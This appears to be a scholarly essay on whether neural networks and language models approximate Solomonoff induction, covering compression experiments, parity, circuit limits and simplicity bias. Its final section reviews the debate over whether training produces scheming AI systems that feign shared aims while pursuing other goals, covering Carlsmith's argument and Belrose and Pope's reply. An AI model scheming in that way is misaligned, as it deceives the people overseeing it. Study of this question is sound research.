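Delétang and colleagues tested this in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2024) with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion weights that DeepMind had trained mainly on text. It compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, a standard format designed for images, reached 58.5%, and FLAC, a standard format designed for audio, reached 30.3%. In *Lossless data compression by large models* (2025), Li and colleagues used models suited to each medium and produced files roughly half the size of those produced by JPEG-XL for images and FLAC for audio.

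These figures leave out the model, which the decoder also needs. At 16 bits per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while each test collection was only one gigabyte, so the results give no useful upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the photographs. They show that a learner that already has Chinchilla can describe new photographs briefly, which is a measure of complexity relative to the information the learner already has. For the text that a model trains on, we can avoid counting the weights by coding each passage before the model trains on it. The decoder can then repeat the training, so it needs only the training program and the codes.

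Compressing well doesn't require a preference for short programs. In 2024, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues looked for that preference more directly. They generated sequences of whole numbers from arithmetic formulas of different sizes and found that GPT-3 models gave higher probability to sequences from simpler formulas. GPT-2 models with random weights also favoured simple strings of bits, so some of the preference existed before training. Ebtekar and colleagues say the experiments with random programs need this kind of prior bias, but they object that Goldblum and colleagues don't explain which language should define low complexity, or why we should expect new problems to have low complexity in that language.

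### Does a language model approximate Solomonoff induction?

In *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, Young and Witbrock (2024) hypothesise that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing method of predicting sequences. In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) make the stronger claim that minimising a language model's loss approximates the Solomonoff prior and that predicting the next token approximates Solomonoff induction.

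Wan and Mei build a family of programs from a trained model. Each program contains the model, a decoder and an arithmetic code for the string $x$, so it prints $x$. Adding up $2^{-\ell}$ for these programs, where $\ell$ is the length of each, gives a quantity $\overline{M}(x)$ that satisfies

$$\overline{M}(x) \le M(x)$$

because $M(x)$ counts these programs along with all the others. As the model's loss on $x$ falls, the arithmetic code gets shorter and $\overline{M}(x)$ rises towards $M(x)$.

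But we could build the same family from any computable predictor, including one that always gives 0 and 1 equal probability. The inequality is a case of dominance, so it shows that $M$ does nearly as well as the language model, but the claim requires the reverse. Zenil and colleagues note that a later version of Wan and Mei's argument assumes $\overline{M}(x) \approx M(x)$ for the text so far. That is most of what the argument was supposed to establish.

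Zenil and colleagues argue that language models are statistical compressors. Given unlimited data, a model minimises its log loss by matching the distribution of its training data, whatever that distribution is. The loss does not count programs or weight them by length. Filtering the data or repeating some of it therefore changes the best forecasts. In Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiments, the preference for short programs came from the program sampler, not from the loss.

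This is right about the loss, but it doesn't establish how a trained model makes its predictions, as Zenil and colleagues acknowledge. A network might still learn a limited form of program search because that helps it predict. With finite data, many functions also have the same training loss, and the network's inductive bias determines which of them training finds. Experiments are therefore needed to find out what a trained model does.

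### Observations that would separate the two views

When a short program generates a sequence with no statistical regularity, a program-weighted mixture's total loss stops growing at roughly the program's length, while a purely statistical predictor keeps losing about the same amount on every symbol. For example, the sequence with ever-longer runs of zeros, which context-tree weighting can't learn, would reveal when a predictor uses only a short stretch of recent symbols.

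The odds a model gives to rival continuations can also help test whether it favors shorter programs. After 0101, the first toy machine gives "repeat 01" 16 times the weight of its rival because its program is 4 bits shorter. Over many such pairs, a program-weighted mixture's odds should roughly double with each extra bit of difference in program length. Only the overall trend matters, since changing the programming language can reverse any single comparison. Goldblum and colleagues' results point in the predicted direction, but a preference for simple formulas could have other causes.

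An Alignment Forum post, *LLM In-Context Learning as (Approximating) Solomonoff Induction*, reports a one-week test of GPT-2 models on 10,000 outputs of random programs, written as 0s and 1s. Although the models had trained on ordinary text, they predicted the outputs far better than context-tree models that had trained on 10,000 similar outputs. The GPT-2 models did only slightly worse than a transformer trained specifically for the task. Larger GPT-2 models weren't consistently better than smaller ones, but did slightly better on long sequences.

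The hypothesis passed a test that it could have failed. But if these programs were like most of Grau-Moya and colleagues' programs, their outputs were mainly repetitive, and a model that had learned from text to continue repeated patterns would predict them well. As with ordinary compressors, success on such data is weak evidence of a preference for short programs.

Zenil and colleagues report a harder test on 26 language models with between 0.8 and 35 billion parameters. The models predicted sequences of digits generated by a known class of 177,591 programs. The test compared them with a simple counting rule that forecasts each symbol from how often it has appeared, the same rule that each coin in context-tree weighting uses. A mixture that gives this rule a weight of 0.1 can never fall more than $\log_2 10$, or 3.32, bits behind it. After 24 symbols, the best model was 4.5 bits behind,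 the median model 36.5 and the worst 128. Over 256 symbols, the three best models levelled off at between 7 and 13 bits behind, while others continued to fall further behind.

We would expect a deficit of 7 to 13 bits from a mixture that gives the counting rule a weight between 1/128 and 1/8,192. The Solomonoff prior for some ordinary machine could easily assign such a weight, so the test doesn't rule out that the best three models approximate a universal mixture. For the models whose deficit kept growing, that growth is the strongest evidence against the approximation, because the deficit of a mixture that dominates the counting rule must eventually stop growing.

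Zenil and colleagues also found that the models gave probability to continuations that no program in the class produces. This is weaker evidence, since $M$ gives every finite string some probability and is not restricted to the 177,591 programs in the class. The models tested were also fairly small, and some had their weights rounded to about two bits each, which could damage their forecasts. Neither larger size nor further training after the initial run clearly moved the models towards a program-weighted mixture.

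### Asking for the program itself

We can also ask a model to write a short program that prints a given sequence. This tests whether it can find an explicit description, which it might do well even if its next-token forecasts are nothing like those of $M$. In the KoLMogorov Test (Yoran et al., 2025), models had to compress text, audio, DNA and artificial sequences in this way. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B both did poorly. Training smaller models on pairs of programs and outputs improved their results on the artificial sequences, but the improvement carried over poorly to real data. The scores come from 2024 models and are a poor guide to current ones, which write far better code.

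Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC* (2026), propose a more open-ended test that combines compression with prediction, gets steadily harder, and avoids questions written around human knowledge. Zenil, one of its authors, and colleagues exempt some recent systems from their criticism of language models. They describe two of these, Fable and Astra, as hybrids that build explicit models as well as predicting text, and consider them better, though still limited, candidates for this kind of induction. A high score for such a system would therefore be evidence about the whole system and wouldn't show that its language model forecasts like $M$.

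A language model can also propose hypotheses, which a separate program weights by their length and their fit to the data. The program then averages their forecasts, as with the toy machines. In December 2025, *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* applied a similar method to small grid puzzles. The method spread probability more evenly over the competing hypotheses than standard Bayesian model averaging, which can concentrate it on one flawed hypothesis. However, the average can't include a hypothesis that the language model never proposes.

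An experiment by Zenil and colleagues suggests that the list of candidates can matter more than the preference for short ones. They used 48 rules, chosen equally from four families, to generate sequences of bits. Each predictor saw 16 bits and had to predict the next 64, and three of the predictors were:

| Predictor | Accuracy on the next 64 bits |
|---|---|
| Equal weight for every candidate rule that fits | 74.8% |
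| More weight for candidates with shorter programs | 65.4% |
| Small transformer trained only on the 16 bits | 54.4% |

Both methods that used a list of candidate rules beat the transformer, but their list included the correct rule, and the transformer had only the 16 bits to learn from. Weighting the candidates by program length gave worse predictions than weighting them equally. The experimenters had chosen the rules to represent each family equally, not by running random programs, so there was no particular reason for rules with shorter programs to be correct more often.

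## Where simple for a network is not short as a program

A trained network that approximated the Solomonoff prior would need few examples to learn any rule that a short program can express. But researchers have found many such rules that networks learn slowly or not at all. If another practical learner succeeds on the same rule, the failure counts against the claim that networks approximate the prior. If no learner with limited computing time could succeed, the failure only shows a limit on how closely any such learner can approximate it.

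### Parity and sensitivity

A very short program can compute parity, the task of telling whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. The program keeps one bit in memory and flips it at every 1. Solomonoff induction therefore makes only a limited number of wrong guesses about parity, however long the strings are.

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) traces the difficulty of parity to its sensitivity. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs of the same length. Parity, majority (whether most of the bits are 1s) and copying the first bit all have short programs, but their average sensitivities differ widely. For strings of 101 bits, the average is 101 for parity, because every flip changes the answer, about 8 for majority, and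 1 for copying the first bit.

A transformer combines information from different positions by averaging, so flipping one bit out of $n$ usually changes the result by only about $1/n$. Layer normalisation can magnify such a small change, because it divides the values in a layer by their spread, which may be tiny. But a slight change to the weights usually makes the spread larger, and the magnification is lost. Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility by moving the weights $\theta$ a small distance $\rho$ in a random direction $\Delta$:

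$$L_{\rho,n}(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\|\Delta\|=\rho}\Big[\big(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x)-T_\theta(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

$T_\theta(x)$ is the network's answer, 1 or −1, for an input $x$ of $n$ bits. They prove that for very small $\rho$ and long enough inputs, the fragility is at least about the ratio of average sensitivity to $n$, minus a correction that shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider. For parity this ratio is 1, which equals the squared change from replacing every answer with 0, halfway between the two possible answers. For majority the ratio falls towards zero as $n$ grows, so the theorem does not imply such fragility.

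The theorem describes the loss around a solution and doesn't prove that training can't find one. In experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits, some of Hahn and Rofin's runs fit parity, and the fragility of these solutions rose steadily with length. For majority and the first bit, fragility was orders of magnitude lower and hardly changed. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) had less success fitting parity with a four-layer transformer trained on 65,536 strings of eight bits. In five runs, the network classified only 50% to 59% of its training examples correctly. More data could hardly have helped, because only 256 such strings exist and each appeared about 256 times on average.

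Sensitivity also affects how much of the weight space a function occupies. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that almost every random transformer, given long enough inputs, has some inputs for which flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. Parity has no such inputs, so the weight settings that compute it at every length have a total probability of zero. The Solomonoff prior, by contrast, gives parity a fixed positive probability.

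The zero probability matters less than it seems to, because the same theorem also assigns zero probability to copying the first bit, which transformers learn easily at ordinary lengths. The result applies only in the limit of long inputs, and it can't explain why one of these functions is easy in practice and the other is hard.

The preference for low sensitivity has advantages too. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) found that this preference was stronger in transformers than in LSTMs, before and after training. When the correct function depended on only a few bits and some training labels were wrong, transformers generalised almost perfectly while LSTMs overfitted. But if the errors are in the input bits instead of the labels, the same preference can make the correct function harder for transformers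 to learn, according to *Trapped by simplicity* (2026).

Hahn and Rofin note that recurrent networks easily fit parity and extend it to longer strings. Since parity also has a short, fast program, it is evidence against the claim that transformers answering in a single pass approximate Solomonoff induction's preference for simple explanations. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) shows that sensitivity also grows in proportion to input length for multiplication, for finding a median, and for deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph.

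### Letting the network take more steps

A transformer can avoid the problem by writing down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on. Each new parity depends only on the previous one and one input bit, so its sensitivity is at most 2, however long the string is. When Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to write these parities, its solutions showed little fragility even at about 300 bits. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that such intermediate steps make parity efficient to solve.

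Language models show a similar difference. Altabaa and colleagues tested five of them with written reasoning turned off, and none solved parity at 128 bits. GPT-5 solved it with reasoning turned on.

Looping the same layers is another way to add steps. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) let the number of passes grow with the input, and their networks learned solutions that worked on strings longer than any in training. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) similarly runs one layer once for each input bit. The network is trained only on the final answer, not on the running parity.

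These results suggest that how simple a function is for a network depends on the whole procedure, not just the weights. Parity is nearly impossible for some networks in one pass, but it can be simple for the same kind of network when it can repeat a step. A claim that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction is therefore incomplete without the number of steps the transformer may take.

### Programs that a fixed-depth network cannot run

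A transformer cannot carry out some short programs in a single pass. Suppose five cards lie in a row, and the input is a long list of instructions for rearranging them. A short program can find the final order by updating a list of five items after each instruction. A transformer with a fixed number of layers has only a fixed number of stages in which to combine the instructions, however many there are.

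Complexity theorists describe this limit with a class of circuits called TC⁰. These circuits have a fixed depth, their size grows no faster than a power of the input length, and their gates can check whether a weighted sum exceeds a threshold. Altabaa and colleagues explain that such circuits can simulate a single pass of a transformer if the transformer's numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If a standard conjecture about circuits is true, TC⁰ circuits can't solve the card problem for lists of every length, so these transformers can't do it in a single pass either.

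The card program takes only a few operations per instruction, so a limit on time alone wouldn't exclude it, and a speed prior would give it nearly as much weight as other short programs. The single-pass transformer therefore falls short of even that weaker ideal. This is a definite failure for one architecture, but the looped transformers described earlier show that extra steps can, in principle, remove it.

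Most failures in experiments have a different cause. TC⁰ circuits can solve all of the following tasks, and Altabaa and colleagues trained the same small transformer on each, at lengths from 8 to 256:

| Task | What a program has to do | Lengths solved |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Count the 1s | All |
| Brackets of one kind, nested to any depth | Count the open brackets | Up to 64 |
| One look-up | Find the last occurrence of a symbol and copy what followed it | All |
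| Two look-ups in a row | Do that twice | 8 only |
| Three look-ups in a row | Do that three times | None |

In an ordinary programming language, changing one look-up to three means changing a single number. Yet the transformer solved the task with one look-up at every length and never solved it with three. Program length is a poor guide to difficulty here, although a larger network or a different training method might do better.

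### Pseudorandom sequences and limited time

Solomonoff induction soon learns to predict the output of a pseudorandom generator with short code and a short seed, but if the generator is secure, no efficient learner can. This limits how closely any efficient learner, including a neural network, can approximate Solomonoff induction.

Favouring fast programs doesn't solve the problem, because a program that contains the generator's code and the correct seed is already fast. The difficulty is finding the seed. A 256-bit seed has $2^{256}$ possible values, and no efficient search can use a secure generator's output to narrow them down. A speed prior gives the output a high probability, but computing that prior takes far too long. A practical learner therefore can't use a short program if it runs too slowly or is infeasible to find.

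Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of structure for learners with limited time. Let $X$ be random data, and let $\mathcal{P}_T$ be the programs that can both produce samples and calculate probabilities within $T$ steps. They choose the program that minimises its own length plus its expected log loss:

$$P^* = \underset{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}{\arg\min}\ \Big\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\}$$

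In this time-limited version of minimum description length, the length of $P^*$ in bits is the epiplexity of the data. The expected log loss of $P^*$ is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much information still looks random to a learner with the same time limit.

For data that always alternate, the entropy and the epiplexity are both small. For a million fair coin tosses, the entropy is about a million bits and the epiplexity is small, because a very short program can specify a fair coin. Finzi and colleagues prove nearly the same result for a secure generator that stretches a random seed to $n$ bits. When the time limit is polynomial, the time-bounded entropy of the output is close to $n$ and the epiplexity is close to a constant. $P^*$ can't simply contain the right seed, because the seed is random.

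A time limit can also make a longer program the better choice. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid turn on and off by a simple rule about their neighbours. A learner with unlimited time can apply the rule as often as necessary, but one with less time may predict better by learning which shapes tend to appear, how they move and what happens when they collide. These patterns take longer to describe than the rule. Limited time is a good reason for a network to learn this longer description instead of the shortest program.

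The order of the data also matters to a limited learner. Reversing a text changes its Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, yet language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse, as Finzi and colleagues point out. Epiplexity can reflect this difference, but in practice Finzi and colleagues estimate it by training neural networks, so the estimates can't independently test whether networks find the best program within a time limit.

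### Shortcut features

A network may also learn a simple rule that fits the training data but isn't the one its designers wanted, as Harshay Shah and colleagues pointed out in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). One standard test joins a handwritten digit to a photograph. Both match the label during training, but only one does in testing. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues found that an ordinary ReLU network relied on the digit. When only the photograph matched the label, the network did no better than guessing among the ten classes.

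Marty and colleagues explain such choices by minimum description length. If a rule takes $L$ bits to describe and loses $h$ bits per label, it costs $L + Nh$ bits on $N$ examples. The best choice changes with $N$, as in this invented example:

| Rule uses | $L$ | $h$ | Total for 1,000 examples | For 20,000 | For 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100 | 0.5 | 600 | 10,100 | 250,100 |
| Digit shape | 2,000 | 0.1 | 2,100 | 4,000 | 52,000 |
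| Watermarks | 10,000 | 0.02 | 10,020 | 10,400 | 20,000 |

Marty and colleagues tested these changes with coloured handwritten digits, where the task was to tell small digits from large ones. The colour was a simple cue that often matched the label. Each image also had a watermark along one edge, which helped to predict the label only if the network memorised many arbitrary patterns. Neither cue was reliable outside the training data. With more training data, the networks switched from colour to shape and did better on new kinds of data. With still more, they switched from shape to the watermarks and did worse.

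The account also predicted when the changes would happen. Making the colour less reliable made the first change happen earlier, and adding more watermark patterns delayed the second. Across versions of the task, the predicted and observed training set sizes at which the changes happened had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks changed gradually, while the account predicts a sudden switch.

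To estimate $L$, Marty and colleagues trained a network on data in which only one feature was informative and added up the network's excess loss before it learned the feature. A rule is "short" in this sense if the network learns it from few examples. The experiment is good evidence that networks balance ease of learning against accuracy, but it doesn't show that the rules they learn first have the shortest programs.

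Solomonoff induction favours the shorter of two programs that fit the data equally well, so it would often take the shortcut too. Recognising a colour surely takes a shorter program than recognising handwriting, and recognising digits probably takes a shorter one than recognising photographs. So a network that relies on these shortcuts behaves much as we would expect if it approximated Solomonoff induction.

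Once the shortcut stops working, Solomonoff induction keeps learning, so if it is given the correct labels, a single clear counterexample eliminates a rule that allows no exceptions. A network whose weights no longer change can repeat the mistake indefinitely. Without the new labels, however, Solomonoff induction would have no evidence against the shortcut either. Background knowledge can change which rule either learner favors. Marty and colleagues suggest that earlier training on varied data makes the intended rule easier to learn, much as background knowledge on a second input tape can shorten that rule's program.

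A better test of the approximation would use a shortcut whose program is longer than the intended rule's. The intended rule could be parity, and the shortcut a weighted sum of the bits with many arbitrary weights. If the training set included only strings on which the two agreed, Solomonoff induction would favour parity. A standard transformer would probably learn the weighted sum, because flipping a bit changes the output for far fewer of the bits than it does under parity.

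### Tasks that reward a different bias

Teney and colleagues also looked for tasks on which the usual preference for simple functions is unhelpful. They let each network's activation function take almost any shape and adjusted it to improve accuracy on held-out data. They then fixed the new function and trained fresh networks with it. They measured complexity by adding up how much the output rose and fell along straight lines between training examples.

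The new activation functions hardly improved on ReLU for classifying images, and those that started as ReLU ended up close to GELU, a smooth variant already in common use. When the network had to output the class of the same images as a number on a scale, the new activation functions improved accuracy, and the more accurate networks computed functions that varied more. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, but the new activation functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity differed between datasets.

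On addition modulo 27, networks with the new activation functions learned about ten times as fast as ReLU networks, and the long delay before generalisation almost disappeared. These networks favoured more complex functions by Teney and colleagues' measure, but modular addition has a very short program. Its output varies a lot because it keeps wrapping round to zero, and the activation function that suited it best looked like a sine wave. In this case, weakening the preference for slowly varying functions brought the network closer to a preference for short programs.

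Solomonoff induction loses to predictors designed for a particular task, so a general learner losing to a specialised one isn't in itself evidence against the approximation. But Solomonoff induction's disadvantage against a computable predictor has a fixed limit, which is low when the predictor's program is short. There is stronger evidence against the approximation when a standard network keeps failing at a task that has a very short program.

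A short program can copy a sequence of any length, but a transformer trained to copy can fail on lengths it hasn't seen. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to copy sequences of 2 to 10 symbols, and the standard design failed completely on longer ones. Encoding positions differently helped, and adjusting the network's non-linear operations helped further, but neither solved the problem. On arithmetic tasks such as four-digit addition, adjusted designs learned two to three times as fast as the standard one. But the designs were so specialised that many did worse than the standard transformer on other algorithmic tasks.

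Adjusting the design for English text gave only small improvements, which carried over to other collections of text. The improvements for computer code were somewhat larger. The standard transformer therefore seems close to a good design for language but far from one for copying or arithmetic, even though those tasks have much shorter programs. Its success on language is weak evidence of a general preference for short programs, because people chose and refined the architecture partly for its performance on language.

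## Whether calling it an approximation explains anything

Transformers learn English far more easily than they learn to copy long sequences, although copying has a much shorter program in any ordinary programming language. To maintain that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction, someone could switch to a reference machine on which English has a shorter program than copying. Sterkenburg argues that such a switch is possible for every possible learner, which would make the claim that a learner approximates Solomonoff induction empty.

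### How any predictor can count as an approximation

The argument has a part about description and a part about advice. The part about description goes as follows:

1. To approximate the ideal, we choose a universal machine and put finite limits on the programs it considers, such as their length and running time. As we raise the limits, the forecasts approach the ideal's.
2. For any computable predictor, we can find a universal machine and a set of limits that leave that predictor as the only program under consideration.
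3. Every computable predictor is therefore an approximation of Solomonoff induction on some machine.
4. Every learner that anyone can build is computable, so calling one an approximation doesn't distinguish it from any other.

The part about advice starts from what makes the ideal good:

5. The reason to treat Solomonoff induction as a standard is that it converges on the true probabilities for every computable source, and it does this on every universal machine.
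6. No computable approximation keeps that property.
7. The advice to approximate the ideal therefore gives no reason to prefer one machine or one approximation to another on a finite amount of data.

A predictor that gives 0 and 1 equal probability, whatever it has seen, illustrates premise 2. We can build a machine that runs this predictor if its program starts with a 0. If the program starts with a 1, the machine requires a thousand more 1s before it behaves like an ordinary universal machine. This machine is universal, but if we consider only hypotheses with codes of up to a thousand bits, the only one is the predictor that never learns. Raising the limit includes the ordinary hypotheses, and the forecasts then approach those of a Solomonoff prior. So by the definition in premise 1, a predictor that never learns is an early stage of approximating Solomonoff induction.

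Sterkenburg compares this to Max Albert's 2001 complaint that Bayesianism is empty because we can reconstruct any conclusion afterwards as the result of a Bayesian inference.

The construction requires us to choose the machine after seeing the predictor. We can instead fix an ordinary machine first and use a stricter definition, on which a learner approximates the ideal if its total loss stays close to that of $M$ on some stated kind of data. The predictor that never learns fails this test, because it loses a million bits on a million alternating digits, while $M$ loses at most the length of a short program. So I think the emptiness argument works only against people who don't state the machine and the data.

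Whether the ideal offers real learners useful advice is harder to answer. Sterkenburg likens Solomonoff induction to the norms of "ideal epistemology", which no real reasoner could satisfy but which real reasoners might approximate. That helps only if each step toward the ideal improves our forecasts, and it may not. In our search for programs on the first toy machine, the forecast of a 0 was 0.50 after one program, 0.40 after two, and 0.86, the ideal value, after three. A learner who had to stop after the second program would therefore have made a worse forecast than with the first alone.

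Without a way to rank approximations, the advice to approximate Solomonoff induction amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible, and Sterkenburg asks, "did we need all this math for that?" Adding that the hypotheses should be weighted by simplicity doesn't help until someone says which codes are legitimate, because every predictor favours short descriptions in some code. Sterkenburg thinks it is more useful to accept that every real learner has a restrictive bias and to work out which problems that bias suits.

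### Shared simplicity in ordinary languages

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argued in 2024 that real datasets and machine-learning models share low-complexity structure, and that this is why one kind of model can do well on so many kinds of problem. The best case for this reply is that people designed the ordinary programming languages and compressors used to measure complexity for other purposes, not to suit neural networks. If one object is much more complex than another when measured in one of these languages, it must also be more complex when measured in the others.

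Suppose that two programming languages can each interpret the other with a program of 100,000 bits. If one dataset is more than 200,000 bits simpler than another in the first language, it must also be simpler in the second. Real differences can be far larger. PNG saves over three billion bits on a gigabyte of photographs, while almost no gigabyte of random pixels can be shortened noticeably. The claim that a learner favours photographs over noise therefore has content in any ordinary programming language, and is false of a learner with a uniform prior.

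This reply answers premise 4 only when the difference in complexity is large. When two functions fit the same training data and their programs differ in length by a few dozen bits, which function is simpler can depend on which ordinary programming language is used. The reply also doesn't address the advice, because it doesn't rank two learners that both favour photographs over noise.

Ebtekar and colleagues ask which language defines low complexity. They also object that an argument from past success is just learning a bias from experience again. This is a good objection to using shared simplicity to justify induction, but it seems less damaging to the explanation of why a particular network classifies particular photographs correctly. There we can take it as a fact that photographs have this structure, just as we can explain why a bridge stands up by citing the strength of steel, without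 solving Hume's problem.

### A qualitative similarity

In the supplement to their 2025 article, Mingard and colleagues noted only an "interesting qualitative similarity" between Solomonoff induction and networks that favour simple functions. Both include every hypothesis in principle, and both have an exponential preference for simpler ones. They suggested exploring whether the formal arguments for the optimality of Solomonoff induction apply to these networks, but did not claim to have shown that they do.

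A network could lack either of these features. A single unit can't compute every function, and a tanh network has no preference among functions in the limit of extreme depth and large weights. So the similarity rules out some networks, and premise 4 doesn't apply to it.

Sharing two features with Solomonoff induction doesn't give networks its guarantees. Those depend on giving every computable predictor some fixed minimum weight, and random networks don't do that even for some very short functions, such as testing whether two inputs are equal. Sterkenburg grants that it is interesting, and possibly significant, that a network's prior resembles the distribution implied by a popular compressor and that this prior matches real data. But he rejects the further suggestion that the compressor stands in for a universal prior, because the findings don't depend on that suggestion.

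I mostly agree, but the mathematics around Solomonoff induction did help to predict something. The coding theorem gave Dingle and colleagues a reason to expect that common outputs would be simple, and Valle Pérez and colleagues then found this in networks. However, the theorem applies to random inputs to a simple map, and it would hold even if no network approximated Solomonoff induction in any useful sense.

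### A baseline for systems with more computing power

Ebtekar and colleagues defend the ideal as a goal for AI systems. Their regret theorem limits how far $M^q$, the version of $M$ that can read everything the learner already has, falls behind any rival predictor. They propose that general-purpose AI systems aim for the same limit, at least when a system has far more computing power than the rival. They also expect the ideal to be a useful baseline for understanding how real systems fall short.

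This reply partly answers premise 7, because it lets us rank learners on finite data. Suppose a rival's code adds 2,000 bits to what two learners already have. The theorem then allows a regret of about 2,000 bits plus a constant. If one learner is 3,000 bits behind the rival and the other is 50,000 bits behind, the first is closer to the standard, and we can tell this without computing $M^q$. The reply also narrows the choice of machine in premise 5, because what a learner already knows is a fact about the learner.

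Limiting the rival's computing power also weakens Putnam's argument. If a learner matched every rival that used at most a thousandth of its running time, there would still be a sequence it failed to predict. But generating that sequence would take about as long as running the learner, so no rival within the limit could use it to outperform the learner.

The difficulty is that the learner needs much more computing power than its rivals. The theorem guarantees that $M^q$ has only a modest regret against a fast rival that contains the seed of a secure pseudorandom generator, but even a trillionfold advantage in computing power wouldn't let a real learner find that seed. Real learners therefore can't reach the baseline against some fast rivals, however much computing power grows in practice, although they might come much closer on text or photographs. Ebtekar and colleagues leave the trade-off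 between time and data to others.

They also expect practical learners to differ from the ideal in kind. A learner with unlimited computation can commit to a universal prior at the start, but a limited learner keeps discovering new candidate programs. Its bias therefore has to build up gradually, more like a scientist who thinks of one hypothesis after another.

Ebtekar and colleagues say there is some preliminary evidence that the most advanced AI systems roughly approximate the ideal. They leave open whether the space of network weights favours all short programs, and they call for research into how much of this bias successful architectures have before training. Their reply gives a way to measure the distance between a network and the ideal, but it doesn't show that the distance is small.

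### Fixing the language before the test

The approximation claim would be easier to test if someone chose a programming language before seeing any results. An experimenter could publish a small universal language and a limit on running time, then search its short programs for a hundred pairs of functions. The two functions in each pair would agree on a set of training inputs and disagree elsewhere, and one would have a program 20 bits shorter than the other's. The experimenter would predict that networks trained on the shared examples usually learn the function with the shorter program. They would then train the networks and compare their outputs on the remaining inputs with those of the two functions.

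If program length had nothing to do with what networks learn, the shorter program would win about half the pairs. The chance of it winning 65 or more would be only about 0.2%, so such a result would be good evidence. But if the experimenter tried a thousand unrelated languages after seeing the results, one or two would probably reach 65 by luck, and a paper that reported only the best language would look just as convincing.

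The two functions in each pair should also have similar compressed lengths and similar sensitivity to changes in the input. Otherwise the networks might learn the function with the shorter program because of one of these other properties. Pairs in which the shorter program computes the more sensitive function, like parity and the weighted sum in the test proposed earlier, would be especially informative. Some networks will learn neither function, and the experimenter should report how many.

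Existing experiments meet part of this standard. Lempel–Ziv complexity dates from the 1970s, long before anyone applied it to the prior of a neural network, so nobody designed it to fit the result. The same is true of measuring simplicity by the length of a logical formula. But neither measure uses a universal language, so these results support only a preference for repetition or for short formulas, while the approximation claim is about programs in general.

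### Preferring simplicity and being right to prefer it

Passing such a test would show only that networks prefer functions with short programs. Whether this preference makes them accurate depends on the problems they face. Mingard and colleagues write that a bias towards simplicity would help explain generalisation *if* it matches the simplicity of real data.

Evidence that a learner prefers simple explanations isn't evidence that simple explanations are more often true. Tests on random networks measure what a learner prefers before it sees any data, so they can't show what the world is like. A preference for short programs can lower accuracy when it doesn't match the problem, as it did when Zenil and colleagues drew rules equally from four families.

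We would be arguing in a circle if we inferred from networks' success that the world is simple, then explained their success by that simplicity. To avoid this, we need a measure of the data's simplicity that doesn't involve the network, such as how much an ordinary compressor shrinks the data.

Daniel Herrmann, in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020), argues that some computer scientists are mistaken to suggest that learning theory proves we should prefer simple hypotheses. They rely on a theorem about "Occam algorithms", which find a hypothesis with a much shorter description than the data. According to the theorem, such a hypothesis will probably be approximately correct. Herrmann proves a very similar theorem that, read in the same way, would support preferring complex hypotheses.

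This is possible because, as with the compression bounds discussed earlier, the guarantee depends on how many hypotheses we allowed before seeing the data, not on how simple each one is. A million very complex programs, fixed in advance, would give the same guarantee as a million short ones.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis responded to Herrmann in *The uses and limitations of Occam algorithms* (2025). Sterkenburg borrows the phrase "decorative prose" from their response and wonders whether it fits Mingard and colleagues' remarks about Solomonoff induction. Either way, Herrmann's argument does not undermine the guarantee, and finding a short hypothesis that fits the data is evidence that the code suits the problem.

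### What to count when predicting an AI system's goals

Similar questions about counting and simplicity arise in a dispute about whether AI systems will scheme, that is, pretend to share people's aims while pursuing other goals. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* describes an argument that they will. According to this argument, a system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because it behaves well in order to pursue that goal later. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the systems that score well, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

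Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would show that networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the training problems has over 430 million digits. A function drawn at random from these would get about one new problem in 20,000 right, but the network generalised. The counting argument also implies that wider networks should generalise worse, because they can compute more functions, but they usually generalise better.

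Belrose and Pope fault the argument for scheming for relying on the principle of indifference, Laplace's rule of treating possibilities as equally probable by default. They put the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith finds a looser version of the argument more persuasive. In that version, there are many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we can explain why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope reply that people once found the same looser argument persuasive when it was applied to overfitting.

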